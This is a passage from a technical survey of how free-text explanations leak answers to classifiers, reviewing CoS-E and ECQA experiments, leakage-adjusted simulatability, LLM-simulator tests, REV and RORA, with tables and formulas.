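A second test checked for leaks without relying on anyone's judgment of what counts as one. Workers saw the answer options and the explanation for each of 100 questions, but not the question, and either picked an answer or said they couldn't tell. The majority choice was correct for 43% of the CoS-E explanations and 78% of the ECQA ones.

A trained classifier can identify more answers from explanations than people can. In a similar test by Rajani and colleagues, people identified the answer from 52% of the version 1.0 explanations, while BERT reached 84.5%. BERT had trained on thousands of explanations paired with their answers, so it could learn, for instance, that an option is usually correct if the explanation mentions it, even when the explanation makes no sense. The share that people can guess is therefore better treated as a lower limit on leakage.

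### The correct option comes first

Sun and colleagues noticed that every ECQA explanation starts with the correct option and then turns to the others. A classifier can therefore find the answer by looking for the first option mentioned, without reading the question. To test for this, they randomly shuffled the explanations' sentences.

They fine-tuned T5-base, the model that Wiegreffe and colleagues used on e-SNLI. Between 5% and 100% of the training questions came with an explanation in its original order, and the rest came without one. The table shows how these classifiers scored on test questions with no explanation, with an ordered one and with a shuffled one.

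| Training questions with an ordered explanation | No explanation at test | Ordered explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (input-only) | 57.00% | 53.32% | 54.95% |
| 5% | 55.45% | 93.94% | 76.66% |
| 30% | 53.64% | 97.46% | 66.91% |
| 100% | 31.44% | 97.79% | 76.33% |

With fewer than 500 explanations, the classifier reached 93.94% accuracy. Shuffling the test explanations then lowered accuracy by 17 points. The words were the same, so the classifier must have been using their order. When 30% of the training questions had explanations, it relied on order even more, and shuffling lowered accuracy by 31 points. The drop was smaller when all the training questions had explanations, for reasons that are unclear.

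A classifier can also learn to rely on sentence order from another dataset's explanations. After training with CoS-E explanations on 20% of the questions, and none from ECQA, T5 scored 83.40% on ordered ECQA explanations and 62.71% on shuffled ones. It had probably learned from CoS-E to choose the option that the explanation mentions. ECQA explanations discuss all the options, and T5 apparently tended to choose the one discussed first.

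Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling the sentences in ECQA explanations before training on them. This weakens the order cue but doesn't remove it, because a random shuffle leaves the first sentence in place half the time when there are two sentences and a third of the time when there are three. Plenty of other leakage also remains. When they attached shuffled explanations to every training question, T5 still scored 96.56% when tested with shuffled explanations. One likely reason is negation, since a sentence ruling out waiting along with a motel, hotel, chair or hospital leaves "people" as the only option, whatever the sentence order. The instructions for the guessing test included a worked example in which the reader finds the answer because the text rules out every other option.

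Shuffling would probably hide even less from current models. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of model-written reasoning and asked models to extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost no accuracy. This shows that a capable model can find an answer in text whose lines are out of order, although the experiment did not train a classifier on explanations.

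### Taking the explanations away

The 31.44% in the table is the most direct evidence on whether T5 learned the task, because without an explanation the classifier has only the question and the options. It had trained on the same questions and correct answers as the input-only classifier, yet it scored 26 points lower and only 11 points above chance. It had learned to get answers from explanations, but had learned very little about answering commonsense questions.

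The drop may also have come from the unfamiliar format, because the classifier's training included no questions without explanations. The classifiers trained on a mixture of both formats scored 53% to 55% without explanations.

But format can't fully explain the drop, because its size depended on which explanations were used in training. When every training question had an explanation, T5 scored 48.24% on test questions without explanations after training on CoS-E, 38.08% after training on shuffled ECQA explanations and 31.44% after training on ordered ones. ECQA explanations are longer than CoS-E ones, so removing them changes the input more. However, the shuffled and ordered versions are equally long, and T5 still scored almost seven points lower after training on the ordered ones, which made the answer easiest to find. These scores apparently come from single runs, so the exact gaps may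 not be reliable.

None of the mixtures helped with unaided questions either. The best of them reached 55.45%, still below the input-only classifier's 57.00%.

Yao and colleagues later found the same collapse, again with T5-base and averaged over three runs. Their classifier trained with explanations scored about 99% on ECQA when given explanations and 36.0% without them, compared with 56.6% for an input-only classifier. Training on all the questions instead of 10% of them raised the input-only classifier's accuracy from 47.8% to 56.6%, but lowered the other classifier's accuracy without explanations from 39.3% to 36.0%. Yao and colleagues concluded that the training taught the model to rely on the explanations and not the knowledge in them.

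CoS-E produces a smaller drop, and one study found none. On version 1.0, Yao's classifier scored 63.4% without explanations, while the input-only classifier scored 67.9%. Rajani and colleagues had found a slight improvement with BERT, which scored 65.5% after training with explanations and 63.8% after training without them. On version 1.11, the scores were 58.2% and 56.7%. The 1.7-point gain on version 1.0 is about 16 of 950 questions, which could easily be chance. The models also work differently, since BERT scores each option separately and Yao's T5 writes out its answer. Both of BERT's gains are far smaller than the 26 points that CoS-E explanations added when BERT could read them at test time.

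### A 47% gain on 59 questions

Sun and colleagues nevertheless concluded that explanations help even without leakage. They report in their abstract that, after controlling for leaked answers, adding explanations to 5% of the training questions improved performance by 47.22% for CoS-E and 57.14% for ECQA.

Both figures are relative. The CoS-E figure corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 40.68% to 59.89%, or 19 percentage points. It was measured only on the 59 questions whose explanations add knowledge without leaking the answer, where the number of correct answers rose from 24 to an average of about 35.

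A bigger problem is the starting point of 40.68%, which the paper describes as the accuracy "without rationales". Its results table shows that this figure belongs to a classifier trained without explanations but tested with them. Unfamiliar text of this kind lowers accuracy. Over the whole development set, CoS-E explanations reduced the same classifier's accuracy from 57.00% to 46.11%. Some of the 47% gain therefore comes from the classifier getting used to having an explanation in its input.

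A fair baseline would be the input-only classifier's score on the same 59 questions without explanations, but the paper does not report it. If the classifier's overall accuracy of 57.00% held for these questions, it would answer about 34 correctly, and the gain would be one or two questions.

When a classifier trained without explanations is given them at test time, its accuracy also varies widely with the setup. ECQA explanations lowered the accuracy of Sun's input-only classifier from 57.00% to 53.32%. In Yao's study, which used the same model but put the word "because" before each explanation, ECQA explanations raised accuracy from 57.2% to 74.6%. On e-SNLI, explanations lowered the accuracy of Yao's input-only classifier from 90.7% to 67.6%. Almost any training with explanations would look like a large improvement over a score that low.

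The 57.14% for ECQA is a relative gain over the same kind of baseline, from 54.95% to 86.35%. The comparison also doesn't control for leakage, because the only precaution was to shuffle the sentences.

The paper has better evidence on what knowledge adds. The next table shows the accuracy of the T5 classifier trained with a CoS-E explanation for every question, for each type of test explanation.

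| Test explanation | Does not leak the answer | Leaks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds no knowledge | 57.97% | 96.34% |
| Adds knowledge | 71.19% | 97.56% |

When explanations neither leaked the answer nor contained knowledge, accuracy was about the same as the input-only classifier's. Leakage alone raised it to 96%, and adding knowledge to leakage made almost no difference. On the 59 questions whose explanations contained knowledge without leakage, accuracy was 71.19%, about 14 points above the input-only classifier's overall score. This suggests that knowledge can help, but the difference amounts to about eight questions, and these 59 may have been easier or harder than average.

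The breakdown also suggests where the gain came from. CoS-E explanations raised T5's accuracy from 57.00% to 78.46%, a gain of about 21 points. If the input-only classifier does equally well on all four groups, explanations that leak the answer account for about 20 of those points, and explanations that provide knowledge without leaking the answer account for less than one, mainly because there are so few of them.

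### A statement that fits either answer

Sun and colleagues also used *QuaRTz* (Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), a dataset whose design prevents this kind of leakage. It pairs 3,864 two-option questions with 400 general statements, such as "More rain causes damper surfaces." A crowd worker wrote a question based on a statement, for example whether more rain causes wetter or drier land. Another worker then changed the question to ask about less rain, so that the other option became correct. Both versions come with the same statement, so a classifier can't find the answer without also using the question.

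T5 scored 70.88% when trained and tested on the questions alone, and 81.51% when trained and tested on the questions with their statements. The gain of 10.63 points amounts to about 83 of the 783 test questions. The size of the gain and the match between training and test inputs make this much stronger evidence than the CoS-E result that a classifier can use knowledge from an explanation.

Tafjord and colleagues had found a similar gain with BERT, from 68.8% to 79.8%. Their results also make simple word matching an unlikely cause, because the statements raised accuracy by 11.7 points on the original questions and 10.5 on the flipped ones. A classifier that just matched "more" in the statement to "more" in the question should do well on the original questions and badly on the flipped ones.

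T5 needed the statements throughout training to benefit from them. When only 5% to 30% of the training questions had one, it scored between 67.86% and 71.51% with statements at test time, no real improvement on the 70.88% it scored without any. The method behind the 47% figure would hide this, because it measures gains against an input-only classifier that also receives the statements. That classifier scored 38.27%, which is below chance, possibly because T5 wrote answers that matched neither option. Against that baseline, 67.86% would count as a 77% gain, even though it is three points worse than using no statements.

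The gain also depends on finding the right statement. In Tafjord's experiment, BERT gained 11 points when each question came with the statement its writer had worked from. When a search system chose from the 400 statements instead, BERT gained 4.9 points, scoring 73.7%.

In the removal test, a drop below the input-only classifier doesn't prove leakage, because a classifier can also come to depend on real knowledge. On QuaRTz, T5 trained with a statement on every question scored 64.67% without the statements, six points below the input-only classifier. The size of the drop is more informative. T5 kept about 70% of the input-only classifier's margin over chance without its statements on QuaRTz, but about 31% without its ordered explanations on ECQA.

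### Explanations from larger models

The 2022 study also trained T5 to write explanations without seeing the answer. Classifiers trained and tested on these explanations scored about 44%, well below the 57.00% for questions alone. T5 had learned from the same training questions it later explained, so its explanations were probably more accurate for those questions than for the test questions. A classifier could learn to rely on the explanations and then be misled at test time.

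T5-base was weak at both writing and using explanations, so some of the same researchers returned to the question with larger models. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023) had five language models write explanations for the CommonsenseQA questions. Flan-T5-XXL, a much larger relative of T5, then answered the questions with the explanations attached. It scored 87% without explanations, 92% with explanations from CoS-E and 99% with explanations from ECQA.

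Each explainer had two prompts, an instruction to explain why the correct option was right and an instruction not to mention the correct answer explicitly.

| Explainer | Free to mention the answer | Told not to mention it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98% | 93% |
| Vicuna 7B | 95% | 74% |
| Alpaca 7B | 91% | 86% |
| LLaMA 7B | 87% | 79% |
| Falcon 7B | 83% | 65% |

Telling the explainers not to mention the answer lowered accuracy by 5 to 21 points. Under that instruction, only ChatGPT's explanations did better than no explanation. With explanations from the other four models, Flan-T5-XXL scored below 87%, so any knowledge they contained did not outweigh the confusion they caused.

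ChatGPT's six-point gain is harder to interpret because, as in the study by Dhaini and colleagues, the prompt included the correct answer and only told ChatGPT not to use its wording. ChatGPT could still describe the correct option or argue against the other four, so the gain may come from background knowledge, from such hints or from both.

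## Scoring explanations by whether they help a second model predict

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score meant to separate useful content in an explanation from hints at the answer. To test whether a model's explanations help an observer understand that model, they measured simulatability, the extent to which the observer can predict the model's output. The observer, called the simulator, can be a person or a second model. It tries to predict the first model's answer, even when that answer differs from the gold label.

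Until then, researchers had mostly judged model-written explanations by how closely they resembled human ones. This measure is misleading when the model answers incorrectly. If the gold label is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A will resemble the human explanation more closely than one that argues for B, even though it doesn't explain the model's answer.

The simplest test of simulatability counts how often the simulator correctly predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation. Explanations such as "The answer is contradiction" get a perfect score if they always name the model's answer, because the simulator only has to copy it. The simulator can also be right without using the explanation if the input makes the output easy to guess.

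### How leakage-adjusted simulatability works

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) tries to correct for both problems. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a simulator to predict the model's outputs from its inputs and explanations.
2. For each test item, have the simulator predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together.
3. Put the item in the leaking group if the simulator is right from the explanation alone, and in the non-leaking group if it is wrong.
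4. Within each group, subtract the simulator's accuracy with the input alone from its accuracy with both.
5. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

In symbols, let x be the input, ê the explanation and ŷ the model's output. Write 1[ŷ|x,ê] for a quantity that is 1 if the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from x and ê, and 0 if it does not. With n₀ non-leaking and n₁ leaking items,

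LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (1[ŷ|x,ê] − 1[ŷ|x]), summed over the non-leaking items

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (1[ŷ|x,ê] − 1[ŷ|x]), summed over the leaking items

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

An invented example with 100 items shows the effect of the equal weighting.

| Group | Items | Right from the input alone | Right with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 63 (70%) | 90 (100%) | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 (50%) | −10 points |

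Over all 100 items, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 69% to 95%, a gain of 26 points. LAS is only 10 because it gives equal weight to the 30-point gain on the ninety items whose explanations leak and the 10-point loss on the ten items whose explanations don't.

Hase and colleagues used T5-base as the simulator. During training they randomly hid either the input or the explanation, so that one simulator could predict from the input, the explanation, or both. Without this step, the simulator relied too heavily on explanations and did worse on inputs alone than a model trained only on inputs. That would have made every explanation look more helpful than it was.

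### Scores on CoS-E and e-SNLI

The researchers scored human explanations and explanations from four model set-ups. In two set-ups, a single T5 model both answered and explained. In the other two, a separate T5 model wrote explanations for the answering model to read. In each pair, one set-up generated explanations from the input alone, and the other from the input and an answer to justify. For the human explanations, the researchers used the human label as the output to predict.

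The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, alongside the simulator's accuracy when it had both the input and the explanation. The CoS-E results are for version 1.0.

| Explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | Accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36% | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11% |
| Same model, from the input | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72% | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05% |
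| Same model, from the input and its answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97% | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31% |
| Separate model, from the input | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87% | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21% |
| Separate model, one explanation per possible answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84% | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53% |

The adjustment changes the ranking on CoS-E. The model that explained its own answer produced the highest simulator accuracy, 92.31%, but its LAS was slightly negative. Human explanations gave a lower accuracy and a LAS of nearly 15. A negative score means that the explanations misled the simulator on the equally weighted average. Individual human explanations can also mislead it. One CoS-E question asks when people buy more products, and the correct answer is "economic boom". The worker's explanation was "being able to use", which is one of the wrong options, and it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

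Hase and colleagues concluded that the best model-written explanations come close to human ones on this measure, and that explainers do better when given an answer to justify than when given only the input. However, the scores can be unstable. The simulator could identify the label from about 97% of the human e-SNLI explanations without seeing the pair, so the other 3%, roughly 300 of the 9,824 test pairs, determine half of the human score. Retraining with two other random seeds gave 1.68 and 5.34 instead of 4.31. With RoBERTa-large as the simulator, the score was −1.09 ± 2.69, indistinguishable from zero. The human score on CoS-E was steadier, between 14.73 and 16.16 over three seeds, perhaps because about 15% of the explanations there do not reveal the label.

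Sorting the explanations into only two groups mattered less. When the researchers instead used the simulator's probabilities to sort them into as many as 100 levels of leakage, the scores typically changed by less than one point.

### People in the role of the simulator

To check whether T5 was a reasonable substitute for a human observer, three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. They predicted each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. No researcher saw the same item in more than one of these conditions.

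Human judgments of leakage agreed with T5's on 78% of the items (a rank correlation of 0.53). Most disagreements concerned explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. People could identify the output from 87 of the 214 explanations in that group, so T5 may have missed leaks in a substantial part of it.

T5 and people agreed less on whether an explanation helped, with a correlation of 0.29. Explanations changed T5's prediction from wrong to right on 159 items, but did the same for people on only 50 of these. People could often already predict the output from the input alone, so the explanation could not improve their prediction.

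Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations from 1 to 5 and kept 902 ratings after removing careless raters. The ratings did not track LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. People evidently like explanations that make the answer obvious, so selecting explanations by human rating may favor ones that leak the label.

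### Training an explainer not to leak

If a score can detect leakage, it might also serve as a training target. Hase and colleagues trained the answering model and the simulator together, giving the answering model a reward for explanations that helped the simulator and a penalty for explanations that gave the output away:

r = α · p(ŷ|x,ê) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ|ê)

Here p(ŷ|x,ê) is the probability that the simulator assigns to the output when it has the input and the explanation, and p(ŷ|ê) is the probability when it has only the explanation. An explanation that states the output makes both probabilities high, so it receives the full penalty. The score is highest when the simulator can use the explanation only in combination with the input. The researchers chose an α of 0.8 or 0.9 based on its effect on LAS, so the penalty had a weight of only 0.2 or 0.1.

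The two training methods gave modest results. The one based on reinforcement learning was unstable. The other, an approximate form of gradient descent, reduced leakage on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21% for the model that explained its own answers, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. Only one of this method's four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 on e-SNLI for the model that explained from the input alone. Even that result is doubtful, because the same model without the special training scored −5.55 and −4.66 with other random seeds.

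### When every explanation leaks

LAS needs both leaking and non-leaking explanations. If all of them leak, n₀ is zero and the score is undefined because the formula divides by n₀. For this reason, *RORA* lists no LAS value for explanations that state the answer outright, which are the worst case of leakage.

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, pointed out that a set of explanations can get a high LAS even if all but one leak. Suppose 100 explanations state the output and one does not. For those 100, the simulator gets 70 items right from the input alone and all 100 right with the explanation, a gain of 30 points. If the remaining explanation changes nothing, LAS is 15, about the same as for human explanations on CoS-E. If it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, LAS rises to 65, and if it does the reverse, LAS falls to −35.

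Sorting the items stops the leaking group from outweighing the other, but an explanation in the leaking group still earns credit for stating the output whenever the simulator could not have guessed it from the input. A positive LAS therefore doesn't prove that the explanations contain anything besides the answer. Reporting LAS₀ and LAS₁ separately would be more informative than reporting their average.

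Pruthi and colleagues avoided the problem by withholding explanations at test time. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples with explanations, then predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs alone. An explanation that only encodes the output doesn't help the student, which already has the output for every training example. They confirmed this with film reviews, using highlighted words as explanations. Trivial explanations highlighted the first tenth of a review if the teacher's output was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. After training on 1,000 reviews, a BERT student matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews if it had trained without explanations, 82.8% if it had trained with the trivial ones and 93.9% with the best genuine ones.

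### Language models as simulators

Training a student for every kind of explanation is slow, and studies with people are expensive. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompted language model instead. The prompt describes the classification task, shows examples with the classifier's predictions, then asks for predictions on new texts. Explanations can accompany the task description or the examples, but never the new texts, because there they would leak the classifier's output.

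ConSim tests concept-based explanations, which describe what a classifier has learned in terms of patterns in its internal activity. Each concept appears in the prompt as a short list of words. For a classifier that identifies occupations from biographies, a concept that supports the prediction "dentist" might appear as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

With GPT-4o mini as the simulator, explanations made no significant difference when the prompt contained the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulator was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself, so they also ran the test with the class names hidden, for example replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0". Explanations produced a clear gain when the names were hidden.

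In September 2026, a team with some of the same researchers published a retest, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026). They used four newer simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B) and six datasets, and tested written rationales and word-importance scores as well as concepts. The classifier had labelled half of the texts in each sample correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator that always gave the gold label would agree with the classifier 50% of the time.

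Given only the task description and the class names, the simulator reached an agreement above 0.7 with the classifier on several datasets. Matching the classifier on every text it labelled correctly contributes only 0.5, so the simulator must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, none of which it had seen. Ambiguous texts and faulty gold labels probably led both models to the same answer.

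Explanations did little to improve agreement. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, adding concepts to the prompt generally raised agreement by one to three points, but adding rationales brought no reliable improvement for any of the three. Llama, the weakest simulator, usually did worse with explanations.

On IMDB film reviews, the simulators predicted the correct label instead of the classifier's output. Given only the task description, each matched the gold label more than 90% of the time. Their agreement with the classifier stayed between 45% and 53% for every type of prompt, about what they would get by ignoring the classifier. Telling Qwen to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered its scores.

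Good and bad explanations also got similar scores. Two methods both averaged 0.712 on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explained "dentist" with words about teeth and dentistry. The other's main concept for "dentist" was a list of academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", marked as evidence against that class.

Poché and colleagues call their interpretation the shortcut hypothesis. They suggest that the simulator mainly solves the task from what it already knows, and that explanations change its answers only slightly. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where unaided simulators did worse than on other datasets. That fits the hypothesis, but the researchers stress that their results do not establish that simulators don't use the explanations.

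### Why hiding the class names did not solve the problem

When the class names are hidden, a simulator can no longer answer "surgeon" just because a biography mentions surgery. It first has to identify which anonymous class corresponds to surgeons, and an explanation can provide that information.

The 2026 study demonstrated this with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which explains each prediction by naming the predicted class. When the prompt contains the real class names, these explanations add nothing, and the baseline scored only 0.002 above the prompts without explanations. When the names are hidden, the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon", so the simulator can classify each biography itself and translate its answer into the anonymous label.

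This baseline contains no information about how the classifier reaches its decisions, yet it beat every other concept method when the class names were hidden. It scored 0.138 higher than prompts without explanations and 0.022 higher than the best genuine method, a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's gain of about 0.12 could also come from revealing the classes, since a list such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentists almost as well as the word "dentist". Replacing class names inside the explanations would not prevent this, because synonyms and descriptions would still identify the classes.

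The original ConSim study treated the gain when class names were hidden as a sign that explanations were working. After the retest, that gain is weak evidence unless it is larger than the gain from a list of class names.

Poché and colleagues recommend that anyone using this kind of test should:

- include many texts that the classifier gets wrong;
- add a baseline that deliberately leaks the label, such as classes-as-concepts;
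- use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report each separately;
- repeat the test with enough random seeds, and report the size of effects as well as their significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from prior knowledge.

They also note that their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently, and that the training data almost certainly included the datasets or similar tasks. A more capable simulator could be better at following the instruction to imitate a classifier, but it would also be better at solving the task directly, so it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

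### Predicting the answer to a related question

Another way to keep the explanation from giving away the output being predicted is to test the simulator on a different input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to say yes about penguins too. The test is whether that expectation is correct, so it doesn't matter that the explanation gives away the answer about eagles.

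Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and resolved moral dilemmas. Five simulators then predicted each model's answer for a profile that differed in one or two features. They predicted it twice, first from the original profile and the model's answer to it, then with the model's explanation added. A gain on the second attempt therefore could not come from learning the original answer.

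The explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Because accuracy was already high without them, the researchers also divided the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, a rise from 80% to 84% is a normalized gain of 20%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to the model being explained.

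Explanations may help a second model predict more through information about the input than through information specific to the model that wrote them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5 mini predict how small open models would answer a second question about a Wikipedia passage. Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning about the first question raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the target was Llama itself, and by an average of 18.2 points when the targets were two other models. About three quarters of the gain therefore also appeared for models that had not written the reasoning, and presumably came from information about the passage.

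Testing the simulator on a related question doesn't always prevent leakage. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage never mentions such an office. The simulator correctly changed its prediction from a date to "no answer".

### Leaking the output and leaking the gold label

Simulatability is about predicting a model's output, whereas the accuracy gains in earlier sections are about predicting the gold label. Published simulatability scores use either target. *REV* (2022) explains that LAS compares the simulator's prediction with the model's output, while a variant by Wiegreffe and colleagues compares it with the gold label and does not adjust for leakage. The 7.77-point gain from human explanations on e-SNLI is a score of the second type.

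For human explanations in these datasets, the two targets are the same, because the label that the person explained is the gold label. For model explanations, they differ only when the model answers incorrectly. T5 answered about 69% of the CoS-E questions correctly in the study by Hase and colleagues. If its explanations had always stated its answer, a simulator could have predicted its output perfectly, but a classifier that copied those answers would have scored the same 69% as T5 alone.

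Leakage of the gold label is therefore the more serious problem for a claim about accuracy. None of the four set-ups in that study changed the answering model's accuracy significantly, although their LAS values differed by more than 20 points on e-SNLI.

When the claim is that explanations reveal how a model works, leaking the model's output is a bigger problem than leaking the gold label. An explanation that states the output spoils the test even if the output is wrong. An explanation that leaks the gold label can lower the score, because on items the model gets wrong, it points the simulator to an answer the model did not give. A test made up mostly of items the model gets right would hide this difference.

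## Discounting the words that reveal the label

LAS groups explanations that give both a sound reason and the answer with those that give only the answer. Two later scores, REV and RORA, are meant to discount whatever in an explanation reveals the label and credit the rest. They also replace accuracy, which changes only when a prediction flips between right and wrong, with a measure that also rises when an explanation makes a classifier more confident in the correct label.

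### Information that a model can use

Both scores build on V-information, the measure of usable information that Xu and colleagues introduced. The V stands for a family of models, such as all the models one could obtain by fine-tuning T5. After reading the input X, this family has the following uncertainty about the label Y:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any model f in V achieves

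Here f[x](y) is the probability the model assigns to the correct label y given x. The penalty −log f[x](y) is zero when this probability is 1 and grows as it falls. In practice, researchers fine-tune one model and treat it as the best in the family.

The conditional V-information of an explanation R is the amount by which it lowers this uncertainty for a model that already has the input:

I_V(R→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,R)

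Suppose the best model gives the correct label a probability of 50% without the explanation and 80% with it. Its penalty, measured in natural logarithms, falls from 0.69 to 0.22, so the explanation is worth 0.47. The value for a single example can be negative, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains as the model doing worse than if it had ignored the text.

If the family contained every possible function, V-information would equal Shannon information. With a real family, even an explanation written from the input alone can add V-information, because rewriting a text can make its information easier to use, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes.

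The basic formula gives full credit for stating the answer. *Chart-RVR* (2025), for example, scores reasoning about charts by how much it raises the log-probability that a large vision-language model assigns to the correct answer, so reasoning that only stated that answer would score very well. The score may also depend on length. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.895 across seven datasets between the V-information of explanations and their average length. However, five of the seven V-information scores were within 0.005 of zero, so the correlation probably depends on the other two.

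### Subtracting an empty explanation

*REV*, by Hanjie Chen and colleagues, addresses explanations that merely join the question to the answer. For a question about where to keep personal mushrooms fresh, a vacuous explanation of this kind is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It gives the answer but no reason for it. REV measures what a real explanation adds to such a sentence:

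REV = log g[r,b](y) − log g′[b](y)

Here b is the vacuous sentence, r is the explanation and y is the label it is meant to support. The model g′ learns to predict the label from the vacuous sentence alone, and g learns to predict it from the sentence and the explanation together. Both are T5 Large models trained with human explanations. A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means the explanation does not support the label.

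On ECQA, vacuous explanations scored high under LAS and the unadjusted score used by Wiegreffe and colleagues, but low under REV, as its definition requires. Hanjie Chen's team also had crowd workers rate explanations from four sources on 230 ECQA questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did, while the other two scores swapped two of them.

A high REV does not mean the answer is right, because y can be a wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-3 and LaMDA, two early large language models, had about the same REV (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly and LaMDA 59%.

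The subtraction works only if g′ is still uncertain about the label when given the vacuous sentence. In NLI, it is unlikely to be, because a sentence like "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" can only mean entailment. Human explanations received a REV of 0.075 in e-SNLI, compared with 0.794 in ECQA. Hanjie Chen's team attributed the low e-SNLI score to the explanations' formulaic style. Many of them are formulaic, but even an excellent explanation would score close to zero if the vacuous sentence had already revealed the label.

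CommonsenseQA leaves more uncertainty because g′ must identify which words in the vacuous sentence are the answer. An explanation can help with that without giving a reason for the answer. *RORA*, by Zhengping Jiang, Yining Lu, Hanjie Chen and colleagues, reports that restating the question scored a REV of 0.436, while human ECQA explanations scored 0.284. This is probably because once g is given the question, whatever else the vacuous sentence contains must be the answer.

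### How RORA works

Jiang and colleagues dropped the vacuous sentence. Their evaluator, the model that predicts the label for scoring purposes, reads the question and the explanation, and its training discourages it from using revealing words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. Use integrated gradients, a method that assigns each word a share of the prediction, and average each word's share over the dataset. Flag the words above a threshold.
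2. Blank out the flagged words and have a T5 model fill the gaps once for each possible label. "The answer is True" then has one version with "True" and another with "False". The gold label of the example stays the same.
3. Train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from relying on the words that differ between them.
4. Compare its predictions on the original test explanations with those of a model that reads only the questions.

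Step 2 usually restores flagged words that have little to do with the label, because they can be inferred from the question and the surrounding text. The researchers can therefore flag many words without destroying the explanation.

Step 3 uses a technique called invariant risk minimization. For an ordinary classifier, the quantity to minimize is

L(Φ) = Σ over e of [ L_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w L_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the slope taken at w = 1

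Φ is the evaluator, and e runs over the possible labels, each of which has its own rewritten version of the dataset. L_e(Φ) is the evaluator's average prediction error on the version for label e, measured by −log of the probability it gives to the gold label. The multiplier w scales the evaluator's outputs and stays at 1, but the slope ∇_w shows whether the evaluator would do better on that version by being more or less confident. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty and was 10 in the main experiments. For evaluators such as T5 that write out the label as text, the penalty uses the probability of the correct label relative to all the permitted ones.

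An evaluator might predict "true" whenever an explanation contains the phrase "The answer is True". In the version rewritten for "true", every explanation contains this phrase, including those whose gold label is "false". The evaluator gets all of those wrong with high confidence and would do better if it were less confident, so the slope is not zero and the penalty applies. An evaluator that does not rely on the phrase avoids these errors.

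The final score is

S(R) = average over test examples of [ log p_Φ(y|x,r) − log p_Θ(y|x,∅) ]

Here p_Φ(y|x,r) is the probability that the trained evaluator assigns to the gold label y given the question x and the explanation r. Θ is the comparison model, and ∅ stands for the missing explanation.

Deleting the revealing words would be simpler, but the gaps can also reveal the label. In "He ___ ride the horse", the form of the verb suggests that the missing words are "did not". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models exploit such traces. Adding a version with gaps to the training data would not solve the problem either, because an evaluator could read the answer where it was visible and reason only where it was missing. The penalty would not prevent this, because the strategy works in both versions.

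### Results on StrategyQA

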